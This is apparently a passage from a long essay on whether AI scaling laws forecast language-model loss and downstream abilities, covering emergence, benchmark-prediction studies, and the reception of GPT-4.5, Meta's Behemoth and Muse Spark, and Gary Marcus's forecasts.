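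Changes of method can move that limit. Stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters towards zero, can prevent much of the overfitting. With this change and careful tuning, loss on a fixed body of text has again followed a power law in model size, although the models with the most parameters per token needed about 30 times the standard weight decay. Advocates of scale could call this tuning, and it is a modest idea, but a developer who had kept the old setting and bought more chips would have ended up with a worse model.

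Synthetic text, which a model writes or rephrases, could add to the supply, but a scaling law fitted to human text does not directly apply to training data that includes it. Filtering, rephrasing and mixing in synthetic text can improve one constant in the fitted formula while making another worse, so a mixture that looks better in small models may lose its advantage in large ones. The best ratio of text to parameters also seems to depend on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. A forecaster who assumes that synthetic data will make up for a shortage of human text needs a new scaling law for the mixture, tested at several scales.

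### What would settle it

At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula and the re-fit predict losses that differ by far more than Delphi's forecasting error. One run of the 2022 recipe at that scale, on the same kind of text, would show which prediction was closer to the actual loss. Nobody has much reason to pay for that run, because a newer recipe would produce a better model for the same price.

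A more realistic test would use models that companies already plan to train. Before a frontier run, the developer would register a forecast of the loss with a range of uncertainty, alongside the predictions of rival formulas and of a curve with a bend. Afterwards it would publish the loss on a fixed set of text kept out of training. An independent organization could hold the forecast if the company wanted to keep its compute and data secret. One accurate forecast would add little to what OpenAI reported in 2023, but accurate forecasts over several generations would support extrapolating the recipe's loss trend for a few more years.

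If a single run missed the forecast, the result would be hard to interpret, since bad tuning or a change in the data could explain it. If the loss came out above the forecast in several successive runs, and neither better tuning nor more fresh text closed the gap, that would be good evidence that the trend was weakening. The test should also include runs with a limited supply of distinct text, because results at larger budgets are most likely to diverge from the small experiments when distinct text is scarce.

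Until such results exist, a forecast to a few hundred times the scale of the fitted runs is reasonable if the training recipe stays the same and there is enough fresh text. At ten thousand times their scale, the forecaster should give a range that covers different formulas for the trend and different values for the loss floor.

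## Whether lower loss predicts what a model can do

Knowing exactly what a model's loss will be would not be enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Forecasters usually want to know about a particular ability, such as repairing a program, but loss is an average over tokens that mostly have little to do with that ability. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict such abilities, though their results conflict less than they seem to. One team found that only 39 percent of tasks improved predictably as loss fell. Another team predicted scores on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about two percentage points.

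### Sharp jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022 Wei and others documented tasks that show emergence, in which scores stay near chance and then rise sharply as models are scaled up. This is a serious problem for extrapolation, because scores at chance don't show whether the rise will begin at twice the compute or never.

Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the task, or from tests with too few questions to detect small gains. For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all be correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

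| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 72 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 164 |

If a task requires 20 independent steps, all of them correct, a model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 per step goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it about 1 percent of the time. In a test with 200 attempts, this large improvement would produce only about two successes. A further rise to 0.95 per step takes the success rate to about 36 percent. Someone who measured only finished tasks would see a sudden jump that they could have anticipated by measuring single steps.

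The average loss would give almost no warning either. The loss on a step is −ln(p), which falls from 0.22 to 0.05 as accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If such steps made up one token in a thousand of the text developers use to measure loss, the average would fall by less than 0.0002.

The argument about scoring helps forecasters who can measure partial progress, but the jump is still real for users who need the whole task done. They get almost nothing from a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 and a good deal from one at 0.95. The calculation also assumes that models never correct their mistakes. A model that corrected half of them would go from 0.80 to 0.90 per step, and its success rate on the whole task would rise tenfold.

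Better scoring removes only some of the irregularity, as Lourie and colleagues note in their review. Du and others have proposed that some abilities become predictable only once the loss falls below a threshold. If so, a forecaster whose models all have losses above that threshold has no trend to extrapolate, even with finer scoring.

### How a lower loss can come with a lower score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice test scores to a specific cause by following the calculation from loss to score in five model families (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024).

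The model first gives the correct option a probability among all the text it could have written. Researchers then keep only the listed options and rescale the options' probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which is scored as either right or wrong.

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases, so that loss alone doesn't determine whether the model gets the question right.

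A model can even get a multiple-choice question wrong that it previously got right, although its loss on the correct answer has fallen. If further training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.10 to 0.20, and that of a wrong option from 0.05 to 0.25, the loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model now picks the wrong option. This kind of reversal is plausible because on several benchmarks the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute grew. A model that has learned what answers to chemistry questions look like will probably assign a higher probability to all the options than before.

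Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely results on each question tracked training compute across a family of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. Rescaling the probability among the listed options reduced that share to 40 percent, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further.

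The Brier score gives partial credit by taking into account the model's confidence in each option, but it was about as hard to predict as the rescaled probabilities. This makes it less likely that smoother scoring will make abilities predictable, since a smooth score still depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible but haven't shown that such trends extrapolate.

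Their standard is demanding, because a benchmark's average can rise steadily while answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong. Gadre and others reported a similar pattern for whole tasks, where performance was hard to predict on any one task but followed a clearer trend when averaged over dozens. Such an average is useful for tracking general progress but less useful for predicting when models will reach a specific ability.

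### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Irregular tasks are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and others. For 18 of them, or 39 percent, the task score followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. In inverse scaling, scores got worse as the loss improved, and in nonmonotonic scaling, they changed direction. Some tasks improved too noisily to extrapolate, and some showed no trend. In breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, and the rise is hard to predict from the flat part.

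So for the remaining 61 percent of tasks, a straight line drawn through the results of small models would not reliably predict the results of larger ones. Models may still improve on these tasks, and on a breakthrough task they may improve enormously.

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, was already well known. McKenzie and others ran a prize for examples of it in 2022 and published the results the next year. One possible cause is that as a model gets better at predicting ordinary text, it gets worse at following unusual instructions. A model that knows a proverb well may finish it in the familiar way even when the user asks for a different ending. Researchers later found tasks on which scores fell at first and then recovered at larger scales, so forecasts that extend a downward trend can also be wrong.

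Changing the text on which researchers measure loss can also reverse a comparison between models. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure their losses on the same separate text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. With loss measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell. With loss measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to be ahead, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

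Whether a task shows a clear trend also depends on how it is tested. Gadre's study and another by Magnusson and others had ten tasks in common, and at least three of them produced noticeably different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results, which used fewer answer options, but followed a clean law in Magnusson's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over Gadre's wider range. Some tasks that look unpredictable may therefore just need data from a wider range of models.

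The study reused data from two projects, which may share unnoticed biases. It also shows only that these laws are unreliable "under current practice". Neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, but training them became routine as people learned how, and the study suggests that forecasting could improve in the same way.

### A law for twelve benchmarks

Researchers at Apple got much better results by leaving loss out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they related test scores directly to compute:

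−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the score corrected for guessing, so that chance performance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a test with four options per question, for example, guessing gives 25 percent on average, so a raw score of 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. A and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark.

The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a slow start followed by a steep rise. The 20-step task suggests one reason why it might work. In that task, −ln(success) is 20 times the loss on a single step, so if that loss fell as a power law of compute, success on the whole task would follow exactly this formula. But Krajewski and colleagues don't offer such a derivation; they describe their law as empirical and leave its explanation open.

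They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over the twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, another set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also tested the more usual two-stage method, which forecasts the loss on correct answers from compute and then the score from that loss. In this comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They think that errors in the first stage grow in the second. The direct law gives advocates of scale some support, since it connects compute to scores. But it achieves its accuracy without using the loss, so the success of scaling laws for loss lends it little support.

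OpenAI had made a similar forecast for GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and predicted GPT-4's result from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI extrapolated much further than Krajewski and colleagues did, but only for one benchmark and one model. It also noted that models could get worse at individual problems as they grew, even when the overall trend was smooth.

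### Why both results can be right

The two studies tested different things, and almost every difference made prediction easier for Krajewski and colleagues.

| | Lourie, Hu and Cho | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 from an earlier study | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Score predicted from | Loss on a separate text | Training compute |
| Training data | Several collections of text | One fixed mixture for each law |
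| Scores near chance | Included | Left out of the fit |
| What counts as predictable | A straight line after transforming the loss | An S-shaped curve that forecasts larger runs |

Keeping the training data fixed may matter most. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. These models had budgets similar to the others' but hardly any code or mathematics to learn from. Compute improved the abilities covered by the training data, which someone had to choose.

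Lourie and colleagues rely on a stronger finding by Mayilvahanan and others. Models trained on the same data had the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differed. But even if loss determines ability, a forecaster wouldn't know what a model with a lower loss than any existing model could do, because nobody has one to examine. That may explain why Branwen could expect new abilities from GPT-3's successors but couldn't name them.

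But according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Liu and others showed in 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a forecaster should treat equal loss as good evidence of similar ability only when the models had the same training data.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores vary too much. This is sensible for fitting a curve, but it excludes the region where emergence makes forecasting hard. They acknowledge that their law becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs by task.

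The extrapolation also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, which takes about 16 months at the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Ord cites. In orders of magnitude, that is less than half the step between one GPT generation and the next. It is reasonable to expect errors of a few points over that range when the training recipe is unchanged and models already do better than chance on the benchmark. Neither study supports a similar forecast for an ability that no model has yet shown.

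### Abilities that small models lack

When every available model scores zero, researchers can make the test easier. van Adrichem and colleagues give a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Without help, Delphi models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP scored near zero on GSM8K. When shown half the words of the solution, even a model trained with about a thousandth of that maximum solved more than 7 percent of the problems.

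Showing a model more of the solution raised its score in much the same way as more compute. If, for example, showing another tenth of the solution had the same effect as tripling the compute, a model shown half the solution should score the same as one with 243 times the compute that is shown none of it. A forecaster can therefore use a small model's score with help to predict a large model's score without it.

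The team fitted such a law to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and used it to forecast the score of the largest Delphi model, which was trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9 percent. An ordinary law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP to the fit improved that forecast by only one point. Simpler forms of help reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several families of models and three benchmarks.

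This is the best evidence so far that emergence can be forecast, but the largest models already existed when the forecasts were made. The team also chose the shape of its law after seeing how families of models behaved, including the large ones. Its main comparison left out cases in which every model scored zero. Forecasts are trivial to check in those cases, but someone forecasting a new ability doesn't know whether it will be one of them. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model, so it can't easily be applied to problems that nobody has solved.

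### What a training budget can buy

All these studies followed models built with one recipe. In observational scaling, researchers look for patterns across the recipes of models that many developers have already released. Ruan and others took this approach in 2024, using the benchmark scores of public models to look for an underlying scale of ability.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given pre-training budget and good post-training. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated roughly 2,000 more. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (which mostly tests knowledge) and 54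 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

They checked whether the estimates lasted by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the estimated limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The later periods were only three months long, so this result shows little about whether the limits hold for longer. Stronger evidence comes from models released up to March 2026, a year after the last of those periods, which mostly stayed below the old limits as well.

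The main exception was mathematics. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best score on the hard problems rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period the data cover, compared with a rise from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since a model of fixed size can be trained with more compute. But a model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 3 used. The estimate of 54 percent for that budget was therefore probably out of date by the end of the period, because developers had found better ways to train models for mathematics.

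Compute also predicted performance less well than the smooth curves suggest. Predicting the same limit for every model, regardless of compute, gave an error score only about a quarter higher than the curve's. Part of that error comes from variation that no forecast could remove, so compute is more informative than the comparison implies. Still, a developer can predict a model's loss from its compute budget alone much better than it can predict the model's scores.

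Zhang and colleagues describe what the best models have achieved, which can differ from what more compute would do for a particular developer, because companies with large budgets may also have better staff and data. Some developers also train their models on material that resembles the tests, which can make scores look more predictable than the underlying abilities. The team found no clear evidence of this on one recent mathematics contest but couldn't rule out a modest effect.

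### What the average loss leaves out

Even knowing a model's future loss exactly may not help much in predicting what it can do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's test scores for the last 80 percent of a training run, using the scores from the first 20 percent and the model's predictions for many individual tokens.

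Over 66 tasks, the network had an average error of 1.99 points without access to the true future loss. The usual kind of formula, which converts average loss into a score, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the team gave it the true future loss at every point.

About 90 percent of the improvement came from using a flexible network that took the early scores as input. Details of individual tokens accounted for the rest, and adding the average loss to the early scores did not help. When forecasting which of two training runs would finish with the better score, the network was right 76.6 percent of the time and the formula 63.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

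However, the network solved an easier problem than forecasting the next frontier model. It could only forecast a run that had already started, and only up to five times the compute used so far. It forecast only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and most of the models were small. A company could use it to stop a disappointing run early, but not to decide whether a model a hundred times larger is worth building.

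### From test scores to useful work

Even accurate forecasts of test scores would not necessarily show how useful a model will be in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real settings. It cites a study in which an AI agent produced working code, but people had to put significant effort into fixing the documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The report came out in February 2026, so the study describes older agents than those now in use. The same problem can persist with newer agents, because a test that checks only whether code runs will give full marks to working code even if no project would accept it.

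Part of the reason is that benchmarks need precise tasks, and developers can train for those. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice medical questions. A model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes admits it doesn't know, but a doctor who relies on the guessing model for a decision is worse off. Real tasks are also vaguer than test questions, and the situation can change during the work.

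An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Two agents can both score 80 percent, one by always succeeding at the same 80 percent of tasks and the other by succeeding at every task 80 percent of the time. An employer can give the first agent the work it does well, but has to check everything the second one produces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, cites research that found recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

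Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. An agent may fail a test because of an incidental problem that a person could fix in a minute, such as a page that doesn't load. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* therefore recommends giving agents long, realistic tasks and enough resources to get past such problems. These trials show what an agent can do at its best, but repeating them hundreds of times is impractical. A handful of trials is too few to fit a reliable curve, so the measurements closest to real work are currently the hardest to extrapolate.

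### A fair test

Developers that register loss forecasts in advance, as Marin does, could also register forecasts of test scores. Someone else should choose the tasks, since a developer can easily pick benchmarks whose scores are predictable. The tasks should include some on which every current model scores near zero, and the model whose scores are forecast should use at least a hundred times the compute of the models used to make the forecast.

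The forecasts would need to beat simple baselines, such as assuming that scores will keep rising at last year's pace. If they came within a few points of the actual scores on most tasks, including several where scores started near zero, a forecaster could reasonably predict when models trained with a known method would gain a specific ability. If only the average over many tasks proved predictable, scaling trends would support forecasts of general progress but not of when models will gain particular abilities.

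A smaller experiment could test whether loss alone determines ability. Researchers would train models with different architectures on the same data until their losses matched, then compare them on many tasks. Large differences would mean that ability also depends on architecture, so even a correct forecast of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do.

A forecast about useful work should predict outcomes that an employer would recognise, such as the share of an agent's code changes that a project accepts and the hours people spend correcting them. Companies already collect much of this information. If they recorded it in the same way for several generations of models, outsiders could check whether benchmark gains had reduced the amount of human work.

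## Forecast gains that did not appear, and forecast limits that did not hold

Advocates of scale have expected large gains that never came, and critics have announced limits that models soon passed. Neither kind of failed forecast shows much by itself about whether progress needs only more resources. A big model can disappoint even if its loss fell as predicted, because users did not value the gain or because its makers promised more than any scaling law predicts. It can also disappoint because its makers made mistakes in training or lacked suitable data. And a model can pass a predicted limit because of a new method, which is what many of the critics had asked for.

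### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger models were falling short of their makers' hopes. Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, described shortfalls at three companies. OpenAI had finished an initial round of training for a model known internally as Orion, and insiders thought it improved less on existing models than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it beat the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

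Every source for these shortfalls was anonymous. Google DeepMind said it was pleased with Gemini's progress, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic pointed Bloomberg to a podcast in which Amodei called scaling laws empirical regularities and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. The Information had published a similar story about Orion in which, according to Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, OpenAI employees said the model was not reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks. Sutskever did speak on the record, though by then he ran a competitor. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*.

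None of these accounts includes a measured or forecast loss, so they cannot show that a scaling law failed, but they do give some evidence of why the expected gains did not appear. Orion did badly on coding questions it had not trained on, and two people told Bloomberg that this was partly because OpenAI had too little code for training. That fits the results of Krajewski and colleagues, whose much smaller models stayed at chance on code when their training data contained hardly any code.

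The complaint about Claude 3.5 Opus was that its performance didn't justify its cost. An Anthropic spokeswoman was still saying in May 2025 that an Opus model was coming soon, and the company released Claude Opus 4 that month. Without public results for 3.5 Opus, outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of a scaling trend or was only too expensive for its performance. The Google report has even less detail, since it doesn't include what the company had expected.

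### GPT-4.5

Outsiders can examine Orion better than the other cases because OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company described the model as its largest and best for chat, and claimed that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities". It also published the following scores, in percent, for GPT-4.5, its existing chat model GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training.

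| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests and scored nearly four times as high in contest mathematics. It also answered 62.5 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o. But a far cheaper model easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and software repair.

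GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times those of GPT-4o. Lockwood considers the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people saw the release as disappointing and as support for the earlier headlines.

OpenAI disagreed. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5's performance matched the company's projection from all its earlier models. Asked whether returns were tailing off, he answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." OpenAI did not publish the projection, so the claim rests on the company's word about its own product. In the same interview, Chen said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o almost 70 percent of the time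 for knowledge work, but the highest preference rate in OpenAI's announcement is 63.2 percent.

An outside estimate in tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* supports the same conclusion. It used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months, assuming that Meta's recipe had changed little in that time. tmychow fitted a curve to their benchmark scores to find the expected score for a model with GPT-4.5's compute, which tmychow puts at ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve.

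This is weak evidence that pre-training returns held up. The curve is based on only eight models from one company, and the compute figures are guesses. GPT-4.5 also had a newer training recipe than Llama 3, and OpenAI credits "architecture and optimization innovations" alongside compute and data. A better recipe could have hidden a weaker return from compute. Post-training has also become more effective over the generations, and perhaps more focused on the tests, as a reader of tmychow's post pointed out.

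The expected gain was small in any case. tmychow estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The published Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.83 at that scale and 1.79 with ten times as much compute. OpenAI's recipe was not Chinchilla's, so the absolute numbers mean little, but this kind of law predicts a reduction of about 2 percent for a tenfold increase in compute. tmychow assumes that a full GPT generation takes a hundredfold increase. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, which is also how Chen justified the ".5".

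Expectations were much higher. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on an OpenAI podcast that should be read with some caution, reports that the team had set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. No scaling law predicts a gain like that. Even Altman's logarithmic formula adds only the same fixed step for each tenfold increase in resources. Users also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini instead of the original GPT-4. Two years of better methods had already given them much of the improvement they might otherwise have credited to scale.

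Measuring the gain was hard even inside OpenAI. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) write in *Meta Superintelligence* that the company tested its experiments for GPT-4.5 on internal code that was supposed to be absent from the training data. (This is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) The model seemed to generalise well, but partway through the run, staff discovered that people had copied parts of that code from public sources and the model had memorised them. OpenAI had also used internal code to forecast GPT-4's loss. Nothing suggests that the same problem spoiled that forecast, but a company can unknowingly test a model on code it has memorised.

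The most likely explanation for the disappointment is that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected for its compute, but few users wanted it at the price. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. It then used less training compute for GPT-5, partly because competitors left it little time, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Data may have limited the next step more than compute did. In Deciphr AI's notes, the GPT-4.5 team say that compute no longer constrains the best models they can produce, and that they need algorithms that learn more from the same text. They also expect scaling laws to continue for a long time.

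### Behemoth

Meta never released Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, to the public. Meta claimed that the model outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*. But unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it significantly. The Journal's story, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025), reports that Meta moved its internal release target from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Meta declined to comment. It had never publicly committed to a release date, according to Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*.

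The New York Times, also relying on unnamed sources, later reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* includes Meta's reply that it had not released everything it had developed.

Patel and colleagues give the fullest explanation, which they present as their belief rather than an established finding. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, so Meta divided the text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block, and the first token in a block had nothing to draw on. A reasoning model writes long chains of thought that run across several blocks. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

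Behemoth was also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts, called experts. A router normally picks the best experts for each token. Meta started with the reverse arrangement, in which each expert takes the tokens that suit it best. This keeps all the experts equally busy, so the chips are too. With T tokens, E experts and an average of K experts per token, each expert takes

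N = K × T/E

tokens. If a training step has 128,000 tokens and 16 experts, and K is 1, each expert takes its favourite 8,000. But a model that is answering users writes one token at a time in each conversation. With 16 conversations under way, each expert has to take one token out of 16, which is nothing like the choice it faced in training. Meta changed to the normal arrangement partway through, and Patel and colleagues believe the model ended up meaningfully worse than if Meta had used that arrangement from the start.

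Meta changed the data during the run as well. It switched from public collections of web text to pages from its own crawler, and then had trouble removing junk and duplicates. It also adopted some design choices without ablations, experiments that change one component at a time to see whether the change helps.

If this account is right, Behemoth didn't test a scaling law, because such laws assume a fixed recipe and Meta changed the recipe mid-run. Bad execution explains the failure better than a limit to scaling does.

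But that gives advocates of scale little support. Meta planned up to $72 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, and its spending did not prevent the model's failure. Knowing how to use the compute was a separate scarce input. An advocate could reply that Meta then bought that knowledge too, by hiring researchers. Patel and colleagues put its typical offer to a leading researcher at $200 million over four years.

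### What Marcus counted in 2026

In March 2026, Marcus announced two failed experiments in scaling, one at Meta and one at xAI. He called Meta's latest model good but not great. For xAI, he relied on its owner Elon Musk's admission that the company was "not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations.

Meta released Muse Spark the next month. Meta says it had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training, changing the architecture, optimisation and choice of data. To measure the benefit, it fitted a scaling law to small models made with the new recipe and concluded that the recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model in Behemoth's family, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta regards Muse Spark as the first rung of a "scaling ladder", on which the company validates the recipe with each model before training a bigger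 one. Patel and colleagues had listed badly managed scaling ladders among Behemoth's problems.

The saving is Meta's own figure, and part of it probably reflects how poor the Llama 4 recipe was. But outside testing supports a real recovery. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, judged that Muse Spark closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Muse Spark was weaker as an agent, scoring 1,427 on a benchmark of work tasks, against 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

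"Good but not great" was therefore a fair description of Muse Spark's work as an agent, but Meta's effort as a whole was not a "failed experiment". Meta credits the recovery to a better recipe, which gives some support to Marcus's headline that scaling is not all you need. The recovery does not support his remedy, because Meta lists ordinary changes and does not mention the symbolic rules or explicit world models he recommends.

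The xAI case is even less informative. Musk was talking about a company that most of its founders had left, and Marcus gives no result from any training run. In August 2026, 9to5Mac reported that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had released Grok 4.6 and claimed that the model matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The company's own claim is weak evidence, but the release doesn't suggest that the experiment had failed.

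### How much a disappointment should count

Advocates of scaling can't blame poor execution every time it fails. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rightly argues that anyone who grew more confident whenever scaling succeeded has to grow less confident when it fails. The post treats the two changes as equal in size, which is correct only if success and failure were equally likely. Someone who strongly expects success should lose much more confidence after a failure than they would gain after a success.

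Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that gains from pre-training are continuing. Suppose also that a big new model has a 5 percent chance of disappointing if they are, and a 40 percent chance if they have stopped. A success raises the forecaster's confidence only to 86 percent, but a disappointment cuts it to 33 percent.

Confidence falls much less if botched runs are common. If a big model disappoints 25 percent of the time while the gains continue and 55 percent of the time when they have stopped, one disappointment lowers confidence that they are continuing from 80 to 65 percent. Behemoth is evidence of about that strength. GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence about the loss trend, because it probably did not fall short of it, but stronger evidence that the trend's next step may not be worth its price.

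### Marcus's wall of 2022

Marcus's best-known forecast of a limit, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), opens with a failed forecast of progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, it had not replaced a single one. The forecast is unusually easy to judge because it has a named forecaster, a specific job and a deadline. Scaling laws for language models did not exist in 2016, so its failure is not evidence against them. Hinton had assumed that a system able to read images could do a radiologist's job, but Marcus points out that radiologists also use written patient histories, which the systems understood little or not at all.

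Marcus's own claims did less well, although several were too cautious to be proved wrong. He wrote that scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, which is true but compatible with any outcome. His complaint that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture comprehension has the same weakness.

His most specific claim was that deep learning might already be running into scaling limits. He cited research at DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The DeepMind model was Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed it later the same month with the same compute, so some of the apparent limit to scaling was due to under-training.

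The forecast limit on reasoning did not hold. GPT-4.5 solved more than a third of the AIME problems without reasoning training, and o3-mini, which had that training, solved 87.3 percent.

Truthfulness is a better case for Marcus. He cited a Google paper which found that bigger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. Three years later, GPT-4.5 still had a hallucination rate of 37.1 percent on SimpleQA. Scale and better training had helped, since GPT-4o's rate was 61.8 percent, but a person who needed correct answers could not have relied on GPT-4.5. o3-mini, the small model that excelled at mathematics, had the highest rate of the three at 80.3 percent, so better reasoning had not made it more truthful.

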